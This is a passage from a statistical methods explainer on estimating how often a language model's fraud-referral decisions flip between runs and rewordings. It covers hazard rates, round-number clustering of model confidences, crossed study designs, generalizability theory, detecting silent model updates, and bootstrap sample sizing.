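The reversal rate does not have to rise with the cutoff. By the first-order rule, it is about half the average gap between two scores, multiplied by the density at the cutoff and divided by the share of cases above it. In survival analysis, the density divided by that share is called the hazard rate.

If scores follow a bell curve, the hazard rate keeps rising as the cutoff moves up. It is constant in an exponential tail, where raising the cutoff by one point always excludes the same proportion of the remaining files. If that proportion is 2 percent and the noise is 5 points, the reversal rate is about 6 percent anywhere in the tail. If a caseload contains a separate cluster of obvious frauds, the hazard rate falls as the cutoff moves up into the gap below that cluster.

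For example, suppose half of the cases have expected scores centered on −2 and the other half on +2. Each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is 0.3.

| Cutoff | Share of positives | Two runs disagree | Reversal rate among positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, in the gap | 50% | 2.0% | 2% |
| +2, at the center of the upper group | 25% | 6.5% | 13% |
| +4, in the upper tail | 1.4% | 1.0% | 37% |

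Moving the cutoff from the gap to the center of a group more than triples the flip rate, even though the judge is equally noisy. The first and last rows have low flip rates because few cases lie near their cutoffs, 0 and +4. Most of the positives are well above the cutoff when it is at 0, but close to it when it is at +4.

This caseload's reliability is 0.98 wherever the cutoff is set. With that reliability, the bell-curve formula for a cutoff at the median gives a flip rate of 6.0 percent, three times the true rate.

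### Probability scores and changes of scale

The fraud model's scores are probabilities, and noise in probabilities is rarely the same size at every score, partly because a score near 99 percent has little room to rise. Statisticians often convert probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. Suppose the model's noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds at every score. On the probability scale, that is about 10 percentage points at 50 percent, 4 points at 90 percent, and less than half a point at 99 percent.

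Moving the cutoff from 50 to 90 percent may reduce flips, but not because the noise spans fewer percentage points near 90. The conversion from log-odds to probability that narrows the noise there also packs the files closer together. Suppose each unit of log-odds around either cutoff contains 10 percent of the caseload. Each point of probability then contains 0.4 percent of the caseload around 50 and 1.1 percent around 90. The average gap between two runs is 11.3 points at the 50 percent cutoff and 4.1 points at the 90 percent cutoff, so multiplying the gap by the density gives a flip rate of 4.5 percent at both.

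A simpler argument needs no approximation. A score is at least 90 percent exactly when its log-odds are at least 2.20. If the agency converts the cutoff along with the scores, each run refers the same files on either scale, so the flip rate is the same. This holds for any conversion that keeps the scores in order and never gives two different scores the same value.

Reliability is one of two other statistics that do change with the scale. Wan and colleagues converted real bar examination scores from two jurisdictions, along with the pass mark, to a scale on which the scores followed a bell curve. The conversion was one-to-one except for a few scores in the tails, so the flip rate should have stayed the same. But the estimated reliability dropped from 0.866 to 0.850 in one jurisdiction and from 0.853 to 0.834 in the other, and the two methods that infer decision consistency from reliability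 gave somewhat different answers on the new scale. With a cutoff at the median, the first drop would raise the bell-curve formula's estimate of the flip rate by about one percentage point, even though no more decisions would flip.

The other is the misclassification rate, because converting scores to probabilities and then averaging them gives a different result from averaging first and then converting. For example, a file with average log-odds of 2.3 and noise of 1 scores 90 percent or above in about 54 percent of runs. Its average log-odds are above the cutoff of 2.20, but its average probability is about 88 percent, which is below the 90 percent cutoff, because unusually low runs fall further on the probability scale than unusually high ones rise. A single run therefore misclassifies the file 46 percent of the time if the expected score is an average of log-odds, and 54 percent if it is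 an average of probabilities. The pairwise flip rate is just under 50 percent in both cases.

### Scores that cluster on round numbers

So far the scores have varied smoothly, but people and language models both prefer round numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research showing that people often say 50 when they mean 47, and that their listeners treat multiples of five as approximate.

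Language models heavily favor round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer test questions and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers accounted for between 78 and 92 percent of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Between 89 and 97 percent of the replies were multiples of five. Raising the temperature to 1 only lowered GPT-5.2's share of multiples of five from 94 to 88 percent. When asked for a number between 0 and 73, the models still chose a multiple of five at least 71 percent of the time, although only about a fifth of the available values are multiples of five.

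Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, found something similar in a different task. They gave 19 models a series of numbers, had them describe each as a probability in words, and then asked them to turn the words back into numbers. Over 150 trials, each model replied with between 8 and 23 distinct values. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the set, used 15.

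When scores pile up like this, the flip rate no longer changes smoothly with the cutoff. Suppose the fraud model gives one file a score of 85 in 20 percent of runs, 90 in 70 percent, and 95 in 10 percent. If the agency refers files that score at least 90, it refers this one in 80 percent of runs, and two runs disagree 32 percent of the time. If it refers only files that score above 90, it refers this one in 10 percent of runs, the flip rate drops to 18 percent, and the usual decision changes from referral to clearance.

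Any cutoff from just above 85 up to 90 gives the same decisions on this file as "at least 90", and any cutoff from just above 90 up to 95 gives the same decisions as "above 90". The agency could therefore move its cutoff from 86 to 89 without changing any decision on this file, but moving it from 90 to 91 would change the outcome of seven runs in ten.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows such a jump for a whole caseload. The model Qwen3-32B labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and gave its confidence in each label, so that a user could reject labels with low confidence. It used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its replies gave exactly 95 percent. One cutoff rejected 23.6 percent of the labels, and the rest were 97.9 percent accurate. The next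 cutoff up rejected 39.7 percent. No cutoff could reject a percentage in between, because the model had given the same confidence for all 140 of the additional sentences rejected.

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. In the 25 usable combinations of model and question set, stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 distinct levels at which to set a cutoff. The scores often ranked the cases well, so the lack of levels was a separate problem from poor judgment. Sun and colleagues also point out that recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, does not help if it preserves the order of the scores, because cases with identical scores still have identical scores afterward.

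A pile of scores at the cutoff does not necessarily mean many flips. If the model gives a file 90 on every run, the file never flips under either rule, although the two rules give opposite decisions. The first-order rule does not work for such a spike. Finding the flip rate requires running each file more than once to see how often its scores land on both sides of the cutoff.

The effect of choosing "at least" or "above" depends on where the round numbers come from. If the model forms a finer judgment and rounds it to the nearest five, "at least 90" works like a cutoff of 87.5 on the finer scale, and "above 90" works like one of 92.5. The flip rate under each rule would then rise and fall with the density of finer scores at its cutoff.

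Some evidence suggests that a language model's judgment is finer than the confidence it states. Before a model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to every digit it might write. Merdjanovska and colleagues used those probabilities to calculate an average confidence for each film review, and got 630 distinct values instead of eight. With these, a user could reach 98 percent accuracy by rejecting 28.1 percent of the labels. But rounding doesn't explain all stated confidences. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 68 percent of Dai and Wang's questions and was right on only 79 percent of those, which looks more like a default reply than a rounded estimate.

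Putting the cutoff between two round values is safer than putting it on one. If a model only uses multiples of five, a cutoff of 88 gives the same decisions as "at least 90", and nobody has to remember which way ties go. Cutoffs between round values also avoid a common programming error that occurs because most computers store decimal fractions inexactly. In many languages, three times 0.3 comes out slightly below 0.9 and fails a test for "at least 0.9".

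### Should the cutoff go where few cases lie?

Placing the cutoff in a gap in the scores reduces flips without more computing or staff. In the two-group example, moving it from +2 to 0 reduces the flip rate from 6.5 to 2.0 percent and the reversal rate among positives from 13 to 2 percent. Fewer people would receive a decision that another run would reverse, which matters if they can appeal or compare their treatment with others'.

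The move changes far more decisions than it stabilizes, so a low flip rate alone cannot justify it. A quarter of all cases in that example have expected scores between 0 and +2, and for every one of them the usual decision changes from negative to positive.

The usual way to choose a cutoff is to weigh the harm from each type of error. Suppose that investigating an innocent person does 1 unit of harm, missing a fraud does 4, and the scores are accurate probabilities. Referring a file with fraud probability p then has an expected harm of 1 − p, and clearing it has an expected harm of 4p. These are equal at p = 0.20, so the agency should refer every file at or above 20 percent.

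If the agency raises its cutoff to a gap at 50 percent, it clears all the files between the two points. If there are 1,000 such files, with an average fraud probability of 30 percent, it misses 300 frauds at a cost of 1,200 units. Referring the files would have cost 700 units for 700 needless investigations, so the lower flip rate costs the agency 500 units.

The flips it avoids may also have been cheap. For a file at exactly 20 percent, referral and clearance both have an expected cost of 0.8, so a flip between them makes no difference to the agency's budget. Flips are expensive only for files well away from the cost-based cutoff, which flip less often unless the noise is large or heavy-tailed. This calculation leaves out unfairness to the people concerned, which is real even when the expected costs are equal.

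Psychologists make the same distinction in signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence the observer requires before acting (the criterion). In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models deciding whether to use a software tool. On one benchmark, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, 65 and 64 percent, with equal weight given to cases that called for the tool and cases that did not. But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, so it needed a lower criterion. Phi used the tool on most cases, including many where it should not have, so it needed a higher one.

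Dong and colleagues then trained several models to act more readily, without significantly changing their sensitivity. Accuracy rose on the benchmarks where a model had started out too cautious and fell where it had been too eager. You can't tell from a gap in the scores whether a judge is too cautious or too eager.

However, few agencies know their costs precisely enough to insist on a cutoff of exactly 20 percent. If an agency knows only that a missed fraud costs between three and six times as much as a needless investigation, the formula allows any cutoff between 14 and 25 percent. Model scores add to the uncertainty because they may not match actual frequencies. For example, GPT-5.2 was right on 85 percent of the questions where it stated 95 percent confidence. Within the range its costs allow, the agency has no good reason to prefer a cutoff with many scores nearby to one with few, so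 it may as well choose the point with the fewest flips. It should check that later caseloads have the same gap in scores, because a gap in one batch of files may be an accident.

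## How should a study that reruns and rewords cases be designed?

To measure judgment noise, an agency has to have the same files judged repeatedly, and identical reruns are not enough. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes a pilot in which a language model scored 20 answers twice and gave the same scores both times. That makes the reliability a perfect 1.000, but the model might have given quite different scores with differently worded instructions.

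### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the judge scores every case under every wording. The agency picks a set of cases, mostly near the cutoff, and writes several rewordings of the question it asks about them. It then runs each combination at least twice, and preferably three times. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on sizing benchmarks, notes that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor", because in a single run the effect of a wording on one particular case cannot be told apart from ordinary rerun noise.

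The agency should record the score as well as the decision, to see how close each file came to flipping and work out what would happen at another cutoff. It should also record failed replies, because dropping those cases may remove the ones the judge finds hardest. In Zhu's main experiment, 30 of 210 replies were unusable, and two of the 15 questions lost all their answers.

When a study rewords a case, everything except the wording has to stay the same. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires rewordings to keep the task, the inserted material, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. By this standard, telling the model to reason step by step is a different procedure. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) instead treats three prompting strategies, one of them step-by-step reasoning, as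 samples from a wider universe of strategies. That suits a study of how much users' habits matter, but the resulting variation would not be a wording effect.

The study should use the same temperature the agency uses in practice. Fixing the random seed, or setting the temperature to zero only for the study, makes reruns agree without making the judgment more dependable. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three models judge the same answers 100 times, changing only the seed. Agreement among the models ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 across the repetitions, so a study with one fixed seed could have reported a value anywhere from poor to perfect agreement.

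A lower temperature can even increase the effect of wording. Suppose a model refers a file in 62 percent of runs with one wording and 38 percent with another. If the model answers with a single word, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.1 moves these shares to about 99 and 1 percent. The two wordings then nearly always lead to opposite decisions, although repeated runs of either one nearly always agree. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Qwen3.6-27B. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut disagreement between identical calls from 35 to 0.6 percent but raised the extra disagreement due to wording from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points.

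### Four parts of a score

The crossed design lets the agency split each score into four parts:

score = case + wording + case-by-wording + run

The case part is the file's expected score. The wording part is how much a wording raises or lowers scores on average across all files. The case-by-wording part is the wording's additional effect on a particular file, beyond that average. The run part is the noise that remains when the same file is scored again with the same wording. For example, a file has an expected score of 52. A new wording adds 3 points on average but takes 4 off this file, perhaps because the wording uses the word "claim" and the file concerns a grant. In one run, noise takes off another 2 points. The score is 52 + 3 − 4 − 2 = 49, and the agency clears the file.

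A wording that shifts every file's score by the same amount moves decisions in one direction. With 200 files per point around the cutoff and no other noise, adding 3 points to every score turns 600 clearances into referrals and changes no other decisions. If the model also has its usual 5 points of run noise, about 910 files move from clearance to referral between one run with each wording, and about 310 move the other way. The flip rate rises only from 11.3 to 12.3 percent, so an agency that looked only at that rate would hardly notice the 600 extra referrals.

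The case-by-wording part instead raises some files' scores and lowers others', so decisions flip in both directions and the number of referrals stays about the same. Raising the cutoff by 3 points would undo the common shift exactly, but no adjustment to the cutoff can undo these scattered flips.

To estimate each source of noise, the agency first measures run noise as the variance among runs of the same file and wording. It then averages the runs for each combination and removes the average effects of the file and the wording. The remaining variance is the case-by-wording variance plus the run variance divided by the number of runs. Suppose the standard deviations are 5 points for runs and 4 for case-by-wording effects. With three runs per combination, the remaining variance is 16 + 25/3, or 24.3, and its square root would overstate the case-by-wording standard deviation as 4.9 points. Subtracting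 25/3 before taking the square root gives the correct 4.

Feng and colleagues tested how much this correction matters by giving Qwen identical inputs under different labels, so the true wording effect was zero. With two calls per combination, the uncorrected estimate was 4.1 percentage points of extra disagreement and the corrected estimate was −0.5. Slightly negative estimates are normal when the true value is near zero, and rounding them up to zero would bias the average across studies upward.

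The number of wordings limits how well a study can measure the common shift. Zhu simulated studies with 210 responses and three wordings, using a judge that never varied under a fixed wording. On average, the studies estimated the wording variance correctly, at about 0.18, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.18 across studies. More responses would not have helped much. If the shifts are normally distributed, the relative error of the estimate is roughly √(2/(V − 1)) with V wordings, which is 100 percent for three wordings and 53 percent for eight.

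This split works when each wording of the question applies to every file. If the agency rewords the files themselves, version 2 of one file is unrelated to version 2 of another, so there is no common shift to estimate and all wording effects count as case-by-wording variation.

### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory, the general method for such splits, in 1963. Each source of variation, such as wording, raters or occasions, is called a facet. The theory is used to estimate how far a score obtained under one set of conditions generalizes to others the user would have accepted. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it separately to human and AI raters of student writing.

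The theory separates absolute decisions, which compare a score with a fixed standard, from relative ones, which compare cases with each other. An agency that refers every file scoring 50 or more makes absolute decisions, so all three sources of noise count. With the standard deviations above, their variances add up to 9 + 16 + 25 = 50. If the agency instead scores every file with the same wording and refers the 500 highest-scoring files, a shift common to every file doesn't change the ranking, so the variance is 16 + 25 = 41.

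A generalizability study (G study) estimates the components of the variance, and a decision study (D study) uses them to predict how well another procedure would perform. In the example, averaging three runs with one wording would leave a variance of 9 + 16 + 25/3, or 33.3, while averaging one run with each of three wordings would reduce it to 50/3, or 16.7, with the same number of calls.

Messing recommends a small crossed pilot for this purpose, and used the method to plan cheaper evaluations. But his calculations concern the average score on a benchmark, so an agency deciding about single files should not copy the resulting designs. On a safety benchmark with 141 items, Messing describes run noise as a large component at the level of single items, but it accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance of the average because it averaged out across items. A person whose file scored 49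 gets no benefit from opposite errors on other people's files.

### Controls

Identical reruns are the baseline for all other comparisons, because runs with different wordings also contain ordinary rerun noise. The reruns should use the same files as the reworded runs and take place on the same days.

The rewordings also need an independent check, before the runs, that they mean the same thing as the originals. Two people who have not seen any scores can compare each rewording with its original and reject it if either finds a difference that could matter to the decision. Reviewers who know which rewordings caused flips may be tempted to conclude that those changed the meaning, and discarding them would remove the effect under study.

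A version with the meaning reversed tests whether the score changes when it should. If a file states that a supplier delivered the goods on an invoice, the reversed version states that the supplier did not, and the score should rise. A model that gave every file the same score would be consistent but would fail this test. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used reversed versions alongside identical reruns and graded rewordings in a study of clinical decisions.

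Finally, the study should include some clear cases, far from the cutoff. Flips in these cases suggest that a rewording changed the meaning or that judgments occasionally contain large errors. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) compared borderline and clear cases when asking models which rules a computer program could check.

### What can go wrong

To keep stored answers out of the reruns, the agency should switch off any caching of replies and, if it can't be sure that worked, add a meaningless reference number to every request, including the baseline reruns. If the replies then start to vary, the earlier ones probably came from a cache. (The number might also have a small effect of its own, so it should vary in the same way throughout the study.)

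Runs done on a single day may miss slower changes in performance. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. Daily and weekly rhythms explained about 20 percent of the variance in the ten-answer averages and moved the average score by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, which implies that the rhythms explained no more than about 2 percent of their variance. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found the average performance of GPT-4.1 relatively stable over five days that included a weekend. Timing is probably a minor source of flips, but spreading the runs over several days requires no extra runs.

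Silent updates are a bigger worry, since the model may change during the study. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a model) every hour for over four months. At six of the ten providers, they detected likely changes at rates of 0.8 to 2.2 per endpoint per year. Their check sends the letter "x" and tests whether the probabilities the model assigns to the first word or word fragment of its reply have changed. Running it hourly would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but many providers do not disclose the probabilities it needs.

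For those that don't, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use inputs on which two replies are almost tied, because at low temperature a tiny change in the model can shift the balance between them. They try each candidate input three times, keep those that give more than one reply, and then sample these again to establish the normal balance. An agency can do much the same with a few files near its cutoff. A new version can change recommendations considerably. When Chandak and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the usual recommendation changed on 6 of their 50 cases.

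The model under test should not write the rewordings. It may produce phrases that it handles unusually consistently, which would make the study underestimate the effect of wording. The size of this bias is unclear, but it is easy to avoid by using people, another model, or fixed templates, as Rhodes did. Chandak and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to draft their cases and split them up for rewording, and it was also one of the three models they tested for sensitivity to wording. Physicians had edited about half of the cases, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

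Choosing the borderline files by the noisy score itself causes a subtler error. Suppose the agency runs every file once and selects those that score between 40 and 60. With 5 points of noise and a flat density, one in five of the selected files has an expected score outside that range, and the selection misses an equal number of files whose expected scores are inside it. As a result, about 14 percent of all flips would occur on files outside the selection, compared with 3 percent if the agency could select by expected score.

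The agency must also not reuse the score it used to select a file as one of the runs it compares. Among files that scored exactly 50 when selected, a second score falls below 50 half the time, so comparing it with the first gives a flip rate of 50 percent. But two fresh runs of these files disagree only a third of the time, because many of the files belong further from the cutoff and scored 50 by chance.

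### Combining flip rates from different sources

If reruns flip 3 percent of decisions and reworded reruns flip 9 percent, it is natural to subtract and attribute 6 percent to wording. The correct figure is usually closer to 8.5 percent. By the first-order rule, a flip rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, and when noise sources are independent, their variances add rather than their standard deviations. So the squares of the flip rates add:

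(flip rate with rewording)² = (flip rate of reruns)² + (flip rate from wording alone)²

Here the variance from wording is 81 − 9 = 72, so its standard deviation is about 8.5, almost three times that of run noise. Eliminating run noise would lower the flip rate only from 9 to 8.5 percent.

The rule assumes that the noise is small compared with the spread of cases, independent between sources, and normally distributed. The noise can be larger than one might expect before the rule becomes inaccurate. For a bell-shaped caseload with the cutoff at the median, the exact answer in this example is still 8.5 percent. But if the two rates were 20 and 30 percent, the rule would give 22 percent for wording alone, while the exact answer would be 26 percent.

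The answer also depends on whether the same files are sensitive to both sources of noise. If some files near the cutoff vary only on reruns and others only with wording, the flip rates add, and 6 percent is right. If the noise is independent and normal but differs from file to file, the answer lies between 6 and 8.5 percent. It reaches 8.5 when the two kinds of noise have the same ratio in every file. Rare, large errors also bring the answer closer to 6, because two of them seldom occur in the same run. Researchers can tell from the recorded scores which situation applies.

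### A sample protocol

With its 10,000 files and cutoff of 50, the fraud agency could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the model version, temperature, question, cutoff and method of analysis, and change none of them until the study ends.
2. Run every file once. Draw 300 files at random from those scoring 40 to 60 and 100 from the rest, and note how many files each group represents, because the estimate for the whole caseload needs these numbers as weights. Don't use the scores from this run again.
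3. Have staff write seven rewordings of the question, which makes eight wordings with the original. Two reviewers who have seen no scores check each one, and the staff replace any that fail.
4. Have staff reword the text of 100 of the borderline files, four times each, and write reversed versions of 50 files. The reviewers check these as well.
5. Make the calls in the table in three rounds, on different days and at different hours, with one day at a weekend. Each round contains every combination once, in random order, so a change between rounds affects all wordings alike.
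6. Before the first round and after each one, run 20 files that scored close to 50 ten more times each. If their average score moves by more than about 1.5 points, which is three standard errors, suspect that the model has changed and repeat the round.
7. Save each reply in full, with its score, decision, time and reported model version. Count unusable replies as a separate outcome.

| Part of the study | Files | Versions of each | Runs of each version | Calls |
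|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | 400 | 8 | 3 | 9,600 |
| Reworded files | 100 | 4 | 3 | 1,200 |
| Reversed meaning | 50 | 1 | 3 | 150 |
| Check for model changes | 20 | 1 | 40 | 800 |

The total is 11,750 calls, slightly more than one pass through the caseload. Before calculating any flip rates, the agency should check the scores on the reversed files. If they have barely moved, the model is not responding to the evidence, and its stability has no value.

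Otherwise, it compares pairs of runs with the same wording and pairs with different wordings. With the standard deviations assumed earlier (5, 4 and 3 points), the first comparison should give a flip rate of about 11.3 percent for the whole caseload and the second about 16.0 percent, which implies 11.3 percent for wording alone. The agency should also count referrals under each of the eight wordings. If one wording produces several hundred more than the others, the agency has to decide which wording it wants, because further reruns can't settle that.

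## How is a flip rate estimated, and how many runs does it take?

Once the agency has judged the same files several times, it can estimate the pairwise flip rate by counting the pairs of runs that disagree. Suppose the model refers a file in four of five runs. Five runs make ten pairs, and the one clearance disagrees with each of the four referrals, so the estimate for this file is 40 percent. For k referrals in K runs, the estimate is

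2k(K − k) / [K(K − 1)]

The estimate for the caseload is the average over a random sample of files.

Putting the observed share of referrals into 2p(1 − p) instead underestimates the flip rate by a fraction 1/K on average, where K is the number of runs per file. Here it gives 32 percent, which would be correct if the file's long-run referral rate were exactly 80 percent, but five runs give only a rough estimate of that rate. The result tends to be too low because the formula in effect also pairs each run with itself, and the two decisions in such a pair always match. The average shortfall is half of the flip rate with two runs per file, a fifth with five, and only 2 percent with fifty.

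The pair count is unbiased, meaning right on average, but it can be far off for a single file. If a file's true referral rate is 80 percent, five runs all agree about a third of the time, and the estimated flip rate is zero. Otherwise the estimate is 40 or 60 percent. Over many such files, the estimates average 32 percent, which is the true flip rate.

Departure from the majority is harder to estimate because the observed majority may not be the file's usual decision. Suppose a file is equally likely to get either decision, so the true figure is 50 percent. If the agency runs it twice, the runs agree half the time and show no departure. The other half of the time, they split, and one of the two departs from whichever decision the agency calls the majority. The estimate therefore averages 25 percent. It rises to 31 percent with five runs and 44 percent with the fifty that Yagubyan used.

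The share of files that changed at least once rises with the number of runs. A file that the model refers 90 percent of the time shows a change in 18 percent of two-run studies, 41 percent of five-run studies and 65 percent of ten-run studies. With two runs, this share equals the pairwise rate. With three, the pairwise rate is two-thirds of this share, because any file that changes has two disagreeing pairs out of three. With more runs, converting between the two measures requires knowing how the decisions split for each file.

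If failed replies leave files with different numbers of runs, the agency should calculate a rate for each file and then average the rates. Pooling all the pairs would give a file with ten runs 45 times the weight of a file with two. When the agency compares two wordings, it can use the observed shares directly, because no run is paired with itself. If the model refers a file in four of five runs with one wording and two of five with the other, the estimated disagreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56 percent.

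### How uncertain is the estimate?

Fifty runs of one file give a precise estimate for that file but almost no information about the other 9,999. The margin of error for a caseload therefore depends mainly on the number of files sampled. It is usually calculated by resampling: a computer draws files at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until it has a new sample of the same size. It keeps all the runs of each file together, recalculates the flip rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the 95 percent confidence interval.

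This is a cluster bootstrap. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* used one with 10,000 resamples, treating each case as a unit. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) resampled whole prompts because each prompt came with four similar candidate answers, which were not independent evidence. If one supplier accounts for 30 of the fraud agency's sampled files, the agency should resample suppliers rather than individual files.

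In Yagubyan's study, 50 runs on each of 29 questions gave 1,450 verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, which departed from the majority 13.3 percent of the time on average. Treating the verdicts as independent would give a margin of error of less than 2 points, but the bootstrap interval runs from 7.7 to 19.4 percent, more than three times as wide. The median question had a rate of only 4 percent, while eight of the 29 had rates above 20 percent, so the average depends heavily on how many unstable questions happened to be in the set. More runs of the same 29 questions would hardly have narrowed the interval.

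The bootstrap fails when no file in the sample flips, because every resample then gives zero and the interval has no width. Suppose the agency runs n files twice each and sees no flips. If the true rate is f, the probability of seeing none is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when f is about 3/n. So 3/n is an approximate 95 percent upper limit on the flip rate, or 1 percent for 300 files. For the 20 answers in Zhu's pilot, the exact limit is 14 percent, so the pilot's perfect reliability was weak evidence of stability, even for identical reruns.

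The limit requires independent pairs, so each file can contribute only one. Ten runs of a single file give 45 pairs, but these cannot replace one pair from each of 45 files.

### More files or more runs?

Suppose the agency can make 1,000 calls. In 10 percent of the files, each call is equally likely to land on either side of the threshold. The other files never flip, so the true flip rate is 5 percent, though the staff don't know this. The table shows the results of dividing the calls in different ways. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

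| Runs per file | Files | Standard error of the flip rate | Chance that a coin-toss file shows a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.97 points | 50% |
| 3 | 333 | 0.96 points | 75% |
| 5 | 200 | 1.12 points | 94% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.52 points | 99.8% |
| 20 | 50 | 2.13 points | almost 100% |

Two or three runs per file give the best estimate. With ten runs, the agency learns a lot about each file, but its sample of 100 might easily include six or fourteen files whose decisions are coin tosses, instead of ten. Three is a good default because the third run reveals more of the unstable files without reducing precision.

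The result would be similar if the instability were spread evenly across files. If every file departed from its usual decision 5 percent of the time, the standard error would be 1.31 points with two runs per file and 1.25 points with ten.

Identifying the unstable files takes many more runs. With three runs each, a quarter of the files that the model refers half the time will get the same decision every time and look stable. For a file that the model refers 90 percent of the time, the agency needs 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one clearance. It could make fewer model calls by running every file three times, then adding runs only for files whose decision changed or whose score was close to the cutoff. Because the noisy initial results determine which files are selected, the agency should leave those runs out when it estimates how often the selected files flip.

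Establishing the usual decision also takes more than a few runs. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to match the 50-run majority with 95 percent probability, and 15 on the more variable questions. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used 20 stored answers from each model to each test question. It compared the decision on each question from 5, 10 or 15 answers with the decision from all 20, and agreement rose with the number of answers on all six benchmarks. Both results somewhat overstate how well small numbers of runs perform, because the smaller sets came from the same runs as the reference.

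### Samples with too many borderline files

An agency that samples extra borderline files has to weight its results before it reports a flip rate for the whole caseload. Suppose that 10 percent of the caseload lies near the cutoff and flips 30 percent of the time, while the rest flips 1 percent of the time. The true rate is 0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 1, or 3.9 percent. If the agency samples 200 files near the cutoff and 100 far from it, about 61 of the 300 will flip, and the unweighted rate is 20 percent. The agency should instead calculate a rate for each group, multiply it by the group's share of the caseload, and add the results. When it bootstraps, it resamples each group separately.

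*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* took one of its samples from a benchmark of recorded actions by AI agents. The sample contained 150 clear cases and 150 ambiguous ones, on which human labels differed depending on how strict the standard was, but ambiguous cases made up only about 10 percent of the benchmark. The even split makes it easier to compare the two kinds, but an unweighted flip rate would describe a caseload with about five times the benchmark's share of ambiguous cases.

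Oversampling borderline files improves the estimate for those files more than the estimate for the whole caseload. In the example, with two runs per file, the weighted rate has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 100 distant files, which represent 90 percent of the caseload. Sampling 100 borderline files and 200 distant ones would reduce the standard error to 0.78 points.

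The distant group also has about a one-in-three chance of showing no flips. If it shows none, the agency should use the 3/n limit for that group. With 100 files, the limit is 3 percent, so distant files could still contribute as much as 2.7 percentage points to the caseload rate, more than two-thirds of the true total.

### Estimating from one score per file

Sometimes each case has only one score. An exam candidate sits the paper once, and an agency reviewing old decisions may find that the provider has withdrawn the model that produced them. Single scores show how many cases lie near the cutoff but not how noisy the scores are, so the noise estimate has to come from another source.

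If the agency can still run the model, a small rerun study is enough. Suppose it has one score for each of its 10,000 files, with 200 files, or 0.02 of the total, per point around the cutoff of 50. It picks 100 files that scored near 50 and runs each twice more. If the two new scores differ by 5.64 points on average, the first-order rule gives a flip rate of 0.02 × 5.64, or 11.3 percent.

With bell-curve noise, 100 pairs are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 8 percent, so the standard error of the flip rate is about 0.9 points. Counting flips directly would take about 1,400 randomly chosen files, judged twice each, to match that precision. The rule is more efficient because it uses the size of every gap, while a count only records whether the two scores fell on opposite sides of the cutoff. But the agency has to assume that the density is roughly flat near 50 and that large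 errors are rare among files far from the cutoff.

That rule works with observed scores, but the single-file formula requires expected scores, and noise makes the observed scores more spread out than the expected ones. Assuming a flat density and 5 points of noise, the table shows the rate at which two fresh runs would disagree and the rate the agency would predict if it mistook the first score for the expected score.

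| First score | Two fresh runs disagree | Prediction if the first score were the expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 50% |
| 55 | 25% | 27% |
| 60 | 11% | 4.4% |
| 65 | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 70 | 0.4% | almost 0% |

The naive predictions are too high at the cutoff and much too low a few noise standard deviations away. These errors cancel if scores are evenly spread around the cutoff. They don't cancel if the cutoff is in the middle of a bell-shaped distribution, because noise moves files away from the crowded center, so too few of them look borderline.

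Lee recommends a correction that restores the right amount of spread. If ρ is the reliability, the expected scores have a standard deviation √ρ times that of the observed scores. The correction moves every score toward the average until the spread matches:

corrected score = average + √ρ × (observed score − average)

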